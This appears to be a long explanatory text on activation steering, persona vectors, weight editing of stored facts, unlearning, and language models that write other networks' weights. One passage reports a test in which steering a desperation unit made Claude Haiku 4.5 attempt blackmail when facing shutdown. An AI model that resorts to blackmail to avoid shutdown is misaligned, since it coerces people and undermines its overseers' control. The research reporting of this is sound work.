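Suppose the toy model's activations average (2.1, 1.8) on sentences about hot things and (0.9, 0.2) on sentences about cold things. The difference is (1.2, 1.6), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the heat direction (0.6, 0.8) from the kettle example. Researchers can also train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction.

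To steer, they add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at one or more layers, usually at every position:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, a 2026 paper on repairing steered activations, found that the added vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer. There is no accepted rule for choosing α, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning. Researchers typically try several strengths on sample prompts and keep the best compromise.

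In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Anthropic took the Golden Gate Bridge direction from its sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet and held the direction's strength at ten times its highest value on ordinary text. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic opened a steered version to the public for a day, and it brought up the bridge in conversations on almost any subject. For example, when asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

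### Too much of a direction

Adding a fixed vector affects every word the model writes, including those unrelated to the concept. Suppose the toy model also has the word "in", with output weights (−3, 2), and its final activation after "She left the kettle" is (−1, 0). The word "in" scores 3 and "hot" scores −0.5, so the model continues with "in", which fits the sentence. In both sentences below, adding αv raises the score of "hot" by 1.1α and lowers the score of "in" by 0.2α.

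| Strength α | Probability of "hot" after "so the water is" | Probability of "hot" after "She left the kettle" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 3% |
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 58% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% |

Raising the steering strength from 3 to 5 gains almost nothing in the first sentence and ruins the second. A model steered this strongly would repeat "hot" wherever possible.

Another problem is that real models usually have more layers after the point of steering, and those layers were trained on the activations that real text produces. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage as a loss of reliability when steering pushes activations outside the region seen in training. In tests on Qwen3.5-27B, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that all 313 answers were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and four at strength 5. Studies measure α on different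 scales, so 3 is not a general limit. A partial remedy is to train a second model on ordinary activations and use it to move steered activations back towards plausible values. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* used this method to express a concept more strongly at the same level of fluency.

### Steering 512 concepts

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried steering on a much larger scale in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which *Science* published in February 2026. They looked for 512 concepts in open models from several families, including Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek. The concepts fell into five classes: fears, kinds of expert, moods, fondness for particular places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace (MIT News, *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*).

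To find the directions, they used a Recursive Feature Machine, an algorithm that learns which directions matter for a prediction. It trains a predictor f to estimate from an activation h whether the concept is present. At each training example, it computes the gradient ∇f, which gives the rate at which the prediction would change if the activation moved a little. It then multiplies each gradient by itself to form a grid and averages the grids:

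M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

The algorithm repeatedly retrains f, each time giving more weight to the directions that most affected its predictions. The concept direction is the main axis (top eigenvector) of the final grid.

Gradients at different examples can point in opposite directions, so averaging them directly can cancel them out. If they are (1.2, 1.6) at one example and (−1.2, −1.6) at another, their average is zero. The averaged grid is (1.44, 1.92; 1.92, 2.56), and its main axis is still (0.6, 0.8). The axis doesn't determine a sign, so the researcher chooses the one that goes with the presence of the concept.

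Finding a direction took less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 examples, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi. Beaglehole and colleagues steered models towards several concepts at once by adding the concepts' directions together, and found newer and larger models easier to steer.

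Some directions changed more than tone. A JavaScript direction made models rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. The researchers checked 15 of the translations that a judge model had given top marks, and 14 ran and passed their tests. They also learned a direction from customers' numerical ratings of appliances. Varying its strength produced lukewarm reviews as well as glowing or hostile ones.

Other steering attempts had mixed results. With a direction for the American football player Cam Newton added, Llama 3.1 8B interpreted a question about whether Newton was born in America as being about him, and answered Atlanta. But when asked about Cam Newton's accomplishments with the direction for Isaac Newton added, the model changed most of the facts but kept the name, describing a 17th-century English mathematician called Cam Newton.

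Beaglehole and colleagues find it puzzling that a direction for detecting a concept should also steer a model towards it. English and Chinese are easy to tell apart because their characters differ, but that gives no obvious reason why adding the direction that separates them should make a model translate. One direction can separate two groups of activations even if moving an activation from one group to the other requires a different direction.

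The results also depend heavily on small choices. Every prompt to Llama 3.1 8B ends with a few formatting markers, and Davarmanesh and colleagues compared directions learned from the activations at each. Directions from one marker steered 75 per cent of the fears and 73 per cent of the moods, while directions from another steered 10 per cent of the fears and 99 per cent of the moods. The original method always used the second of these markers and steered 49.3 per cent of all 512 concepts. Choosing the marker separately for each layer, based on its attention to the instruction containing the concept, raised this to 78.2 per cent, and further refinements raised it to about 95 per cent. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

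### Steering compared with asking

The prompts used to derive the fear-of-marriage direction told the model to play someone afraid of marriage, so a designer could use that instruction instead of steering. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that steering can bring out concepts in ways that prompting cannot. Success on the 512 concepts doesn't establish this, because the test measured only whether steering worked.

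AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. Models answered ordinary requests while working in a concept such as baseball. A judge model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F), and combined the marks:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any mark is zero, so an answer that keeps mentioning baseball but ignores the request gets no credit. Prompting did much better than sparse autoencoders or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

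Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had been unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of their directions had poor labels. They relabelled directions using the tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept only the best matches and chose a steering strength for each. Steering then performed almost as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting. Because only the best matches were kept, the result is less informative for a designer, who normally starts with a concept and may find that no good direction matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage and think it more useful in research than in products.

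*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two small Gemma models. In addition to the three AxBench marks, it measured knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and other possible side effects. No activation-steering method got more of the concept into the answers than a written instruction did without also causing more side effects overall. The table below gives the results for the smaller model, as changes on the judge's scale of 0 to 2. A-PSR is a steering method that learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token.

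| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English and other languages | Loss of fluency, English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 and 0.20 | 0.01 and 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 and 0.47 | 0.03 and 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 and 0.58 | 0.07 and 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 and 0.61 | 0.26 and 0.58 |

In the other languages, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, difference-of-means steering added the concept about as strongly as in English but did more than twice the damage. This qualifies the *Science* paper's encouraging results on transfer, since a concept can carry over to a new kind of prompt while the answer gets worse.

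Steering sometimes outperforms prompting. *MetaSteer* (2026), which adapts its intervention to the context, reports higher AxBench scores than prompting. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that steering was better than a written instruction at producing most of seven styles of question, although fluency fell at high steering strengths. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures. This seems reasonable, because adding one direction can strengthen a disposition but is a poor way to supply the many facts an imitation needs. Across all the behaviours in that paper, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones.

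For most changes of style or subject, a designer should try instructing the model first. Steering is more attractive when the designer needs to adjust the strength of the change continuously, or when the model follows the instruction poorly.

### Which directions have any effect

Directions that look the same to a researcher can have different effects. In preliminary findings from Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two transcoder units that were both active when a model had to name the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

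The researchers then looked at which later units each unit affected. To reduce interference, they adjusted the connection weights for how often each pair of units was active together. The unit that had shown no effect fed into others that produced colours as numerical codes for web pages. When the researchers changed the question to ask for the code for green, suppressing this unit switched the answer to the code for blue.

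To see whether this helps with prediction, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar units. In each group, only one unit changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the researchers scored each ranking by the position of the right unit, from 0 for first place to 1 for last. Random guessing would average 0.5. Opus did barely better than that, at 0.446, when given the usual descriptions, which list the texts that activate a unit most and the words it promotes. Adding the downstream connections improved the score modestly, to 0.355.

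The connections also distinguished between units that all seemed to represent desperation. Most fed into units for discussing desperation, while one fed into units for acting on it. When the researchers tried these desperation units on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the test where an email assistant faces shutdown, only the one linked to acting on desperation made the model attempt blackmail.

Choosing among different concepts may be easier than choosing among units that look alike. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how well the concept at each layer lined up with the model's output. The score correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with how strongly difference-of-means steering worked. A designer could use it to rule out unpromising layers before testing any steering strengths, but would still need access to the model and examples of the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering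 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats predicting the result of steering from a description of the behaviour as a long-term aspiration.

### Detecting and damping character traits

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same arithmetic to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure can build the vector from a plain description of the trait. It prompts the model to show the trait in some answers and avoid it in others, then takes the difference between the two groups' average activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 100 answers for each trait, from 20 questions combined with five wordings of the instruction.

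A designer reads a trait from an activation in the same way as heat, and weakens it by subtracting a multiple of the trait's vector while the model generates text. This is useful when fine-tuning for another purpose has made a model more sycophantic. Designers can also apply the vectors during training to stop the trait from developing.

Subtracting a fixed amount can overshoot. In the toy model, subtracting 2v brings a reading of 2 down to zero, but a reading of 0.5 down to −1.5. A model that was hardly sycophantic in a given conversation might become needlessly contrary. In tests of persona vectors, *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text lost coherence when researchers damped a trait too far, and did so sooner and more steeply when they amplified one. Standard measures of knowledge and fluency did not predict this loss, so a designer who checked only those could miss it.

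*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extended the approach to 53 traits, including 17 that matter for a model acting as a clinician and nine for a model working as an agent. Measuring this many traits could be useful for monitoring a model even where damping them works badly.

### Side effects and how far designers can predict them

The most detailed map of steering's effects is in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026). They defined 67 behaviours, such as being concise, taking initiative and admitting uncertainty. They steered three open models towards each behaviour that responded reliably, and measured how all the others changed. Steering towards one behaviour typically had 22 to 33 side effects. The median side effect moved a judge's score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction.

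Most of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering tended to make models either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Between 18 and 26 per cent of the pairs with clear effects both ways had opposite effects like these.

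The usual shortcut of checking whether two directions are similar can't predict these opposite effects, because the similarity between A and B is the same as between B and A. Even the best similarity measure explained only 23 per cent of the variation. Ong and colleagues did better by using unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer typically spreads to later ones, then applying a probe for each behaviour to the predicted result. For the side effects they flagged as important, this method correctly predicted the direction of change in 68 to 78 per cent of cases. A designer could use such forecasts to decide what to test.

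Designers can also set a limit on the damage in advance. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose the strongest steering that lowered scores on protected tests by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Some of the resulting interventions still harmed abilities that the tests didn't cover, or worked less well when the model wrote freely. Steering can also damage some abilities much more than others. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their logical form, whether or not the content was believable. Performance on factual questions fell sharply while formal logic often held up better, so testing only logic would have missed most of the damage.

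Mistakes are easy to undo because steering leaves the model's weights unchanged. But the designer has to add the direction on every run, and anyone who runs the weights without the steering code gets the original behaviour. When αv is the same for every text, a designer could instead store it in the model as a constant that the layer always adds. Everyone who runs the model would then get the change, along with its side effects, even in conversations where nobody needed the change.

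## Rewriting stored facts in the weights

A designer might edit a model's weights to make it place the Space Needle in Paris without changing anything else. The edit is meant to take effect only when the Space Needle comes up, by changing how a layer responds to that subject. Minsky expected such small, targeted changes to fail in trained networks, but the first tests suggested he was wrong.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

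A transformer's layers of neurons, which engineers call MLP or feed-forward layers, have incoming weights that set the activations and outgoing weights, W, that turn them into what the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the outgoing step as a lookup. The list of neuron activations is a key k, the layer's output is a value v, and the weights link them:

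v = Wk

On this view, the activations at the end of the words "Space Needle" form a key that identifies the tower, and the resulting value encodes facts about it, including that it is in Seattle.

To find the layers that do this, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 facts. In the first run they recorded its activations on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the second they added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third they kept the noise but restored the original activations in one part of the network, and measured how much of the probability came back. This procedure is called causal tracing. Neuron layers in the middle of the network stood out at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring their outputs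 recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers.

### The ROME edit

If those layers really look up facts, it should be possible to write a new fact into one of them. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, does this in three steps:

1. Find the key k\*. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings, and average the neuron activations at the name's last token.
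2. Find the value v\*. Keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to search for a layer output that makes the model say "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*.

Many changes to W would satisfy the third step, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs what the layer already stores. Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values, and assume that training has made W the best possible fit of WK to V. Because W is already the best fit, adding a change Δ raises the squared error on the old keys by exactly ‖ΔK‖². ROME therefore minimises ‖ΔK‖² on the condition that (W + Δ)k\* = v\*. With C = KKᵀ, setting the derivative to zero under that condition makes every row of ΔC a multiple of k\*, and the condition then fixes the multiples:

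Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The first bracket is the gap between the value the designer wants and the layer's current output. The second bracket sets how strongly each key triggers the change. Multiplying a column by a row gives a grid whose rows are all multiples of one another, which is what "rank-one" means. Nobody has the model's full list of keys, so ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text.

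A two-dimensional example shows how the edit works and how it can go wrong. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W returns every key unchanged. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and its new value is (0, 2). The gap is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), so Δ has the rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), and the edited matrix W + Δ has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
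|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the Space Needle | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a similar subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited one, so its value doesn't change. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited one and now gives exactly the new value. If it belongs to another Seattle landmark, the edit has changed the stored location of both landmarks to Paris. When C reflects that keys like (0.6, 0.8) are common, the formula tilts the edit away from them, which reduces this side effect but does not remove it.

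Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, to test ROME. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits succeeded essentially every time, and 96 per cent of the time when the question was reworded. For similar subjects whose answer should not change, the model still preferred the old answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded every time, but afterwards the model preferred the old answer for similar subjects only 40 per cent of the time.

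Some of the edited model's text was more impressive than its scores. An edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine also affected sentences that weren't directly about his field. The model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine and a collaborator of the physician Joseph Lister. Its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change.

### Thousands of facts, and protection for the rest

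ROME edits one fact at a time, and its exact condition on each new key is a poor basis for thousands of them. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drops that condition and minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and R holds the gap for each, the change is:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

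C₀ has the same role as C but is multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ as the identity, the edit goes halfway. The Space Needle's key now gives (0.5, 1), and the similar subject's value also moves half as far.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers so that no single layer changes much. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It first computes what the stream should contain after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each step MEMIT runs the model again, because a change to one layer alters the keys in all the later ones.

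AlphaEdit tries to protect old facts completely. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions that those keys hardly use. A projection matrix P removes everything else from the edit. Any change of the form ΔP then gives zero when multiplied by a protected key, so the layer's output for that key stays the same however large the edit is. With K_p holding the keys of earlier edits, the full formula is:

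Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Suppose the designer of the toy edit protects the similar subject's key, (0.6, 0.8). The edit can then use only the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6). Without the term I, which only keeps the change small, the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (2, −0.5). The Space Needle's key gives (0, 2) as required, and (0.6, 0.8) still gives (0.6, 0.8). But the unrelated key (0, 1), which ROME's edit did not affect, now gives (0.75, −0.5), so protecting one key has moved the side effect to an unprotected one. Protecting (0, 1) as well would leave no direction for the edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for edits, though still a finite amount.

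The published scores on CounterFact show both the progress and the cost.

| Method and model | Edits | New answer preferred | The same, reworded | Old answer kept for similar subjects, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000, one by one | 50% | 50% | 84%, then 50% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000, all at once | 99% | 89% | 84%, then 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 2,000, in batches | 66% | 65% | 89%, then 52% |
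| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000, in batches | 99% | 94% | 89%, then 68% |

Choosing at random between the old and new answers would score 50 per cent, so ROME's row shows a ruined model. AlphaEdit's last figure is more surprising, because the method comes with a proof that it preserves old knowledge. The proof covers only the sampled keys, so it doesn't guarantee that facts about a similar subject outside the sample are preserved. It also requires directions that the sampled keys never use. Real keys use nearly all directions a little, so AlphaEdit has to treat some weakly used directions as unused.

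### Facts that ought to follow

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and in the same city as the Louvre. Two benchmarks from 2023 test whether models draw such conclusions, which the scores so far do not measure. RippleEdits tests facts that an edit implies, and MQuAKE uses questions that combine an edited fact with others. On both, models that correctly repeated an edited fact often failed to use it to answer other questions.

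Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, measured the gap for newer methods. They applied a long series of edits to Llama 3.1 8B with AlphaEdit and let the model answer in its own words. It gave the new answer to 69.5 per cent of the edited questions, but correctly answered only 8.6 per cent of the questions that depended on an edit. On a version of the model trained for step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 46 and 7.6 per cent, and the unedited model scored 4.4 per cent on the dependent questions.

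The design of the edits partly explains this. The edited layer outputs ROME's new value when it receives the key for "Space Needle", which forms at the end of that name. A question about famous towers in Seattle doesn't contain the name, so it may not produce the key. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction, so after changing what the model says about the Space Needle, a second edit is needed to change what it says about Seattle's landmarks. MEMIT has the same limit.

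Ren and colleagues got much better results with a simple alternative, which stores the new facts as text outside the model, looks up the relevant ones and puts them in the prompt. On the reasoning model, it correctly answered 90 per cent of the questions about edited facts and 45 per cent of those that depended on an edit. It beat every weight edit they tried, although each answer took longer because the model had a longer prompt to process. This is a strong reason not to edit the weights if the only goal is for a model to use up-to-date facts. The method is less useful to someone who wants to give away the weights with the change already made.

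### Where a fact seems to be, and where editing works

ROME and MEMIT both edit layers chosen using causal tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layers that tracing identifies for it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at nine layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer.

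Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that editing methods normally change, but this made no difference to how well the edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, facts that tracing linked more strongly to the layer were very slightly harder to edit. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8 per cent.

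ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. This also weakens the original argument, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Edits probably work so widely because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong new value can outweigh the old fact wherever the model keeps it. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods. They also designed a task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing did help to predict success on this task, but choosing one good layer for all facts still worked better than following the trace for each fact.

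Tracing can correctly identify which activations carry a fact without helping a designer choose which weights to change, even though the designer might expect it to help.

### Letting the model finish its sentence

Most early evaluations tested edited models under easier conditions than they would meet in use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering tests and edited models to correct the ones they got wrong. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods fixed 38.5 per cent of the errors on average, compared with about 96 per cent under the usual evaluation.

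Most of the difference in scores came from how researchers marked the answers, and the new questions were only a little harder than the old ones. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model in the usual test sees "Horacio" and predicts only the next token, so a model that would have started with the wrong name still gets credit for the surname. The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. On Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 95 per cent with this cutoff and 48 per cent without it. Without the cutoff, some models repeated the new answer over and over. One gave the right date for April Fools' Day, 1 April, but then added that it ends at noon on 2 April.

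Adding instructions to the prompt helped models to stop and raised ROME's score to 56 per cent. So a single edit is often useful, but far less reliable than the near-certain success originally reported. After 1,000 successive edits, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2 per cent of the edited questions correctly. A form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5 per cent, but it badly damaged answers to unrelated questions.

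Yang and colleagues found that new edits weakened earlier ones. They used MEMIT to insert 100 facts in five batches and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch worked well initially but got worse with each new batch, and later batches worked less well from the start. MEMIT did better when all the facts were inserted at once, which fits its formula, but that is little help to a designer who doesn't yet know what corrections will be needed later.

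### Damage that the edit scores miss

AlphaEdit was meant to solve this problem, and up to a point it does. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) matched its main scores after 2,000 edits on all three of the original models. On a newer model, Qwen2.5 3B, AlphaEdit gave one of the best results so far for a long series of weight edits, with 99.8 per cent of edits succeeding and the score for similar subjects falling only from 84 to 80 per cent.

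AlphaEdit did not work on every model or for longer series of edits. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which probably breaks the method's assumption that the new value will be added unchanged. By 5,000 edits, success had fallen to about 50 per cent on all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested at that length. GPT-J recovered to 98 per cent at 10,000 edits, but they could not tell whether the recovery was real or a fault in the test. Even at 2,000 edits, the models that passed the probability tests often wrote incoherent text. A bug in the published code for generating text was part of the cause, but fixing it did not solve the problem in the edited models.

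A model can also keep a perfect edit score after losing most of its other abilities. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B with AlphaEdit. Edit success stayed at 100 per cent, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63 per cent to 27.5, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Anand estimated the old keys from a smaller sample than usual, which may have weakened the protection. But two of the study's four other combinations of model and method collapsed in the same way, including MEMIT on a Mistral model.

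Qwen kept most of its general knowledge after MEMIT edits, scoring 60.5 per cent, and the damage was subtler. Anand asked about facts that no edit had touched, and gave the model a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document about each. The unedited model answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly, and the edited model 45 per cent. General damage to the weights doesn't explain the drop, because random changes severe enough to cut the MMLU score to 37 per cent did slightly less harm to the model's ability to judge which answers to trust.

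The harm was also spread across the five layers that MEMIT had changed. Applying any one of the changes alone had almost no effect on how much the model relied on documents versus its own memory, so a designer who checked the layers this way would have found nothing wrong. Undoing any one of the changes removed only about half of the effect.

Ren and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why small edits do so much damage. A layer's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts the activations by an amount c along a direction where they normally vary by s, the relative change is:

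r = |c| / s

A shift of 0.02 is trivial along a direction that normally varies by 10, but it is twice the normal variation along a direction that varies by 0.01. Repeated edits add up, and the directions also start to drift. In ROME and MEMIT, larger relative changes went with worse performance, but both the changes and the performance loss grow with the number of edits, so this does not show that one causes the other. For AlphaEdit, the size of the relative change did not reliably predict performance. It is also unclear how much the model uses the directions that normally vary little.

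### Whether removed knowledge is gone

A designer may want to remove knowledge, such as someone's private details, rather than replace it. This is called unlearning. Most methods train the model further to get the unwanted material wrong, and include ordinary text in the training to preserve its other abilities. If the model then fails to answer, the knowledge may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but unable to reach the output by its usual route.

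Further training can show whether unlearning removed a fact from the weights or only hid it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the others. They chose facts so that learning one would not help the model recall another, so any tested fact that came back must have survived in the weights. For facts from the model's original training, retraining restored 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

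Lee, Foote and colleagues reported a similar weakness in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), where a little further training reversed the effects of common unlearning methods. They got more durable results by partly randomising a copy of the unlearned network and training it to imitate the unlearned network's outputs. Those outputs no longer show the unwanted knowledge, so the copy is unlikely to relearn it. This procedure takes far more computing than an edit, and it rebuilds much of the network without locating the knowledge.

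### A concept or a route

Swapping one country for another through the Jacobian lens changed several related answers at once. Editing a concept in the weights should also change related answers, and the change should last. ROME's edit to Pierre Curie partly did this, since it changed the model's prose about him as well as its direct answer. Most of the other evidence suggests that weight edits add a new link between a subject's name and an answer and leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged.

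An edited model can also return to the old fact. When Ren and colleagues edited a model that reasons in writing before it answers, it could produce the right next word but then return to the old fact in its reasoning, or invent a story to reconcile the two. Longer answers give the other routes to the old fact more chances to affect the output. An edit can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Language models that edit another network's weights often write their own keys and values, and in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) found that accuracy with one such editor fell to 13 per cent when the prompt had a different format.

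An edit that redirects a model to a new answer is sometimes enough, such as when a designer needs to correct one date in a model that will only answer short questions. It works poorly for changing what a model knows about a subject, and relying on it to keep information secret is risky.

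## Using language models to read and edit another network's weights

ROME and MEMIT follow fixed formulas, so a designer must choose in advance which fact to change and in which layers. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology left such decisions to a language model. Their blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, describes giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asking it in ordinary language what a network did, how to repair it, or what weights a new one should have.

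They call this weight-space programming. It uses no gradient descent. In some of the eight experiments, however, Astra could run code and test its changes, and critics disagree about how much of the success came from that testing. Replications and criticisms appeared within the month. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated all eight experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, seven of them on new networks.

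### Small networks that play games

In the simplest experiment, Astra had no tools. It received the weights of four game-playing networks as printed numbers, with one row for each input. The inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid with several channels, and the prompt explained what each channel showed, such as the player, moving objects or obstacles. Astra named all four games (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway) without a list to choose from.

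It also identified which of three small image generators drew circles, which drew squares and which drew triangles, but it sketched the shapes as outlines, while the generators produce filled ones. It used the middle layers of three 7.2-million-weight language models to work out whether each had learned Python, English or Japanese written in Latin letters, and it listed exactly which of their attention heads copied earlier text.

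For the repair experiment, the researchers chose a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp and stalled. Astra changed about 6,000 of the network's 171,664 weights (3.5 per cent) in a single reply. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

Astra also wrote networks from scratch, using only a game's rules and source code. Its Breakout network scored 517.4 on average, compared with 25.3 for a network trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The trained network was better at Seaquest, by 88.9 to 53.1, and slightly better at Asterix. For Go on a 9 × 9 board, Astra wrote a network of about 1.5 million weights without running it, and this first version beat two small trained networks. After up to 50 batches of practice games, it beat a trained network of the same size that had learned from 20 million games.

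In Kundu's experiments, Claude repaired a network for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and raised its success rate from zero to 100 per cent. It also raised a moon-landing network's success rate from zero to 85.6 per cent. Every control network that Claude edited or wrote without feedback implemented a textbook solution, which helps explain how this is possible.

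For MountainCar, the textbook solution is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving. A network can do this with a positive weight from velocity to "push right" and a negative weight from velocity to "push left". If the weights are 100 and −100 and the velocity is 0.03, the outputs are 3 and −3, so the car pushes right. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) compares writing weights this way to compiling a program, which researchers had already done for transformers with purpose-built software.

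People can't easily turn a known solution into thousands of working weights by hand, but doing so doesn't require much understanding of the original network. Claude may have repaired the MountainCar network by writing a good strategy over the bad one, without finding out what was wrong with it. This approach is of little use for a language model, because nobody has a textbook solution to write into its weights.

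### Stopping a small model from looping

The experiment that drew the most attention was on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights that writes out its reasoning before answering. On mathematics problems, it often repeated the same reasoning until it reached a limit of 32,768 tokens. In an early sample, 85 of 96 answers reached the limit, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the work.

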